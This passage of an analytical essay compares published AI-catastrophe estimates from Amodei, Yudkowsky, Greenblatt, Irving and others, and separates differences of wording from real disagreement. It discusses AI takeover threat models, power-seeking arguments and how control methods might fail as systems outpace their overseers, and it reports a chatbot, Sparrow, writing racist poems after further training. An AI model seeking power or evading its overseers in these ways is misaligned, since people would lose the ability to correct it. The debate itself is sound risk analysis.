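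Some people think q is low. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests asking for two separate numbers, one for superintelligence built soon with present techniques and one for all things considered. A reader objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number might drastically overestimate the danger. The reader also predicted that people would keep quoting it as a forecast. Two such numbers can be far apart. Paul Christiano has warned about building superintelligence without better alignment, yet his overall estimate is 15% over three years.

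Musk's estimate differs from Yudkowsky's for another reason. If Musk expects today's methods to lead to superintelligence and q is 90%, his 10 to 20% becomes at most 11 to 22%. But he also expects humans to lose control of it, which is close to what Yudkowsky believes. Musk expects an AI that nobody controls to be good for people in most cases, while Yudkowsky expects it to kill them. Comparing their p(doom) figures shows how much they disagree, but not that they disagree mainly about what happens after humans lose control.

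Benjamin Mann's estimate of 0 to 10% becomes at most 11% with the same q. Even if he thought S was only 50% likely, his upper bound would be 20%, so wording can explain very little of the difference between his estimate and any of the pessimists'.

### Which description fits Amodei?

Amodei's views differ on the two parts of the book's condition. He expects the techniques to stay much the same. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described powerful AI as "likely similar to today's LLMs [large language models] in form", although the architecture or training might change. He saw a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few years. He also thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help, so superintelligence would presumably follow soon afterwards.

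If "very strong" means 90% and "likely" means 80%, the chance of superintelligence by present techniques is about 72%, so his risk given S is at most about 35%. On this reading, at least 60 points of the gap between him and Yudkowsky are real disagreement.

His view of the other part, present understanding, is less clear. He is optimistic about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and wrote that Anthropic can now identify tens of millions of "features" in its model Claude that correspond to ideas people understand. He also hopes that training Claude on a constitution, a document of values and principles, will give it a stable and decent character. If he thought there was only a 40% chance that understanding would still be roughly at its present level when superintelligence arrives, q would fall to about 29% and the limit would rise to 87%. He could then agree with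 Yudkowsky about nearly everything except how much researchers will learn before then.

Whether this counts depends on how different the new understanding has to be. If any sufficient advance counted as different enough, the book's claim would be nearly empty, because it would mean only that superintelligence is fatal unless people know how to make it safe. The words "anything remotely like" suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares mean a much larger change than a few more years of the same research would bring. In that case, the progress Amodei hopes for would still fall within their condition, and q stays near 72%.

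The arithmetic doesn't show which of these readings is right, but Amodei has also addressed the pessimists' argument directly. He rejected the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and later in the essay he rejected even the claim that something will go wrong by default. Both statements are about the AI that companies are building now, and they conflict with the book's claim whatever his 25% covers, so most of the gap between him and Yudkowsky is real disagreement.

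They agree about one important step. Amodei pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thinks that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He doubts that it would choose to. If a fairly good shot means 70%, even a 35% risk of catastrophe from a takeover would require only about a 50% chance that the AI tries. The chance of an attempt would be lower if some of the 35 points were for other dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus. So he can think that an attempt is not probable, as he wrote, and still give 25%.

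The argument Amodei rejects is roughly that training AI systems to reach many different goals teaches them to seek power in general, because power helps with nearly all of those goals, and that they will sooner or later seek it at humanity's expense. He calls this a vague argument that people mistake for "definitive proof". He thinks it wrongly assumes that an AI model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from. He does take a weaker argument seriously, namely that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that a very capable model could do terrible damage with it.

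Amodei's critics reply that he is judging future systems by present ones. One argued that seeking power works because of how the world is, however anyone trains an AI, and that economics, biology and computer security are full of examples. On this view, a system that doesn't seek power will be less capable than one that does, so even if a careful company builds the first kind, somebody else can build the second. A defender answered that an AI can know that power would help and still not pursue it. A very good programming agent might recognize that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software, but just write the software because its training shaped it to think about code. The defender has a point about today's systems, but neither argument shows how an AI far beyond human ability would behave.

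Irving and Amodei disagreed about this long before either published a percentage. Irving recalled that they sketched the disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019, when they worked together at OpenAI. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well when scaled up. Irving expects a sudden change when models become better than the people supervising them, and all of today's evidence comes from before that point.

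Irving gave an example from his time at DeepMind, where researchers had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions politely but wrote horribly racist poems. Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and Irving accepts that better models may generalize good behaviour better, but he doesn't want anyone to rely on that.

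The dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions and assumed that people act responsibly. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that this amounts to believing that "operational excellence" and moderate caution are enough, which Amodei asserts more than he argues. Mowshowitz, whose p(doom) was 70% in 2025, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Both men are describing the risk if companies behave well, but their answers differ greatly.

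### The argument over "doomerism"

Amodei's January 2026 essay opens with a warning against "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He argues that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they used the language of religion and science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He writes that this made a backlash certain, and that by 2026 policymakers were paying too little attention to the risks. He adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation through AI are just as unhelpful.

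Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed with the essay's main message that AI poses massive risks, but objected to this part of it. He thinks it is reasonable to believe that an AI takeover is very likely, and that Amodei seemed to dismiss this belief along with the people who express it badly. He wrote that some people who give high numbers are sensationalist, but so are some who give low ones, and Amodei wouldn't want to be judged by them. He added that some members of Anthropic's alignment science team consider the risk much higher than Amodei does. Mowshowitz went further in *On the Adolescence of Technology* and called Amodei's use of "doomerism" a slur.

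Taken literally, Amodei's definition doesn't condemn high numbers. A person can reach 80% by careful analysis, and he wrote that many people have thought about these risks soberly for years. But he set out only two opposing positions, that AI can't go rogue at all and that it inevitably will, and then argued for something in between. This leaves out people like Greenblatt, who doesn't claim that a takeover is inevitable but thinks it far more likely than Amodei seems to. Greenblatt is right on this point, because showing that doom isn't certain doesn't show that 40% or 80% is too high.

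Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%. He counts cases in which AI systems gain most of the world's resources by means that people would consider illegitimate, whether or not many humans survive. His figure is narrower than Amodei's 25%, which may include terrorism and dictatorship. Greenblatt's figure is 1.6 times Amodei's, but if takeovers account for, for example, 10 of Amodei's 25 percentage points, Greenblatt thinks a takeover is four times as likely as Amodei does.

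Greenblatt also estimated that the risk of takeover would be perhaps 20% if Anthropic were the leading company and had a three-month lead to use for safety. That is below Amodei's 25%, so a list that left out these conditions could make Greenblatt look like the more optimistic of the two. He thinks a lead of two or three years, used well, would make the risk substantially lower, but he doesn't expect any company to get one.

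Greenblatt worries mainly about speed. He thinks that once AI systems do the research, they could quickly become so much more capable than humans that nobody could understand or correct what they do, and that present methods of control would then probably fail. The companies hope to use AI to improve those methods as they go, which he thinks might work but could fail for several reasons. He complained that Amodei hardly discusses AI this capable. Amodei's country of geniuses has 50 million inhabitants who think ten times as fast as people, and another critic asked about 50 trillion who are far cleverer and think ten thousand times as fast. A defender replied that this is the wrong place to start, since humanity will face the smaller country first and must survive it to reach the larger one.

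The defender's reply suggests another way part of the gap could be verbal. If Amodei's 25% is mostly about the country of geniuses, and Yudkowsky is thinking of the far more capable systems that come later, they are estimating different events. But Amodei expects AI to speed up its own development, so on his view the later systems should follow soon after. Unless his estimate covers a very short period, it should include the risk from them.

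Readers of the January essay also noticed that Amodei was himself fatalistic about slowing AI. He considered it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. One reader asked how he could be so sure of this when he criticized others for being sure that alignment would fail. Greenblatt thought governments could verify and enforce an agreement to slow down, though he didn't expect them to want one.

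By September Amodei had come to support a slowdown. That brings him closer to Greenblatt, who already thought two or three extra years would make a large difference. If Amodei now expects a slowdown to happen, q also falls a little, because researchers would have time to improve on the present understanding before anyone builds superintelligence. He has not said how likely he thinks a slowdown is.

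### Is a leader who says 25% on the pessimists' side?

People also make the opposite mistake of treating every worried expert as a supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares. The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, quotes Bengio's 20% and Hinton's figure of more than 50% on its page of experts on catastrophe. The page also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction. Because he wrote only "could", his statement is consistent with a probability of 2% or 90%.

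Such quotations are good evidence that serious people think the danger is real, but not for the claim in the book's title. With q at 90%, a leader who gives a total of 25% thinks there is at least a 72% chance of avoiding catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. The book puts that chance at roughly zero. Soares evidently disagrees with such a leader on this point, since Briefly reported that he called odds as high as 25% "wildly optimistic".

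Amodei's 25% estimate supports pessimists such as Yudkowsky when the listener's own estimate is lower, and counts against them when it is higher. Suppose that two people each give his opinion as much weight as their own. One who put the risk at 2% would move up to 13.5%, while one who had just read the book and put it at 95% would move down to 60%.

Evan Hubinger's position shows that someone can agree with much of the pessimists' argument without accepting their conclusion. He wrote that Anthropic is "not clearly on track to" solve alignment for superintelligence, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). That is close to one of the book's main premises, that present understanding is not good enough. His figure of more than 10% within a decade is compatible with full agreement with Yudkowsky if he sees only about an 11% chance of superintelligence by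 present methods in that time, because 11% × 95% is about 10%. If he thinks superintelligence is 80% likely, he could agree with Yudkowsky only if his own estimate of catastrophe were at least 76%. "More than 10%" has no upper limit, so it allows even that, but it would be a strange way to express an estimate that high.

Amodei also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what to do. They want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. They think even a 5% risk would justify one, so Amodei's 25% would too. Amodei agrees that 25% is too high, but he wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe and outside evaluators to check that they do. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who shared his 25% estimate but expected less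 benefit from AI, or trusted governments to enforce a ban, could reasonably side with Yudkowsky and Soares.
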